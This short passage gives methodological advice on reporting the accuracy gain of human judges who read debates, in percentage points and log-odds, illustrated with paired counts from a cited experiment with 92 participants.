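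Researchers should also give results in at least two units, such as percentage points and log-odds, so that readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the choice. When judges answer before and after receiving help, four counts are enough to calculate the gain in percentage points, in log-odds or as a share of errors removed, along with its sampling error. For example, of the 92 people who read debates in Carro and colleagues' main experiment, 34 were right both times, 19 went from wrong to right, 4 went from right to wrong and 35 were wrong both times.
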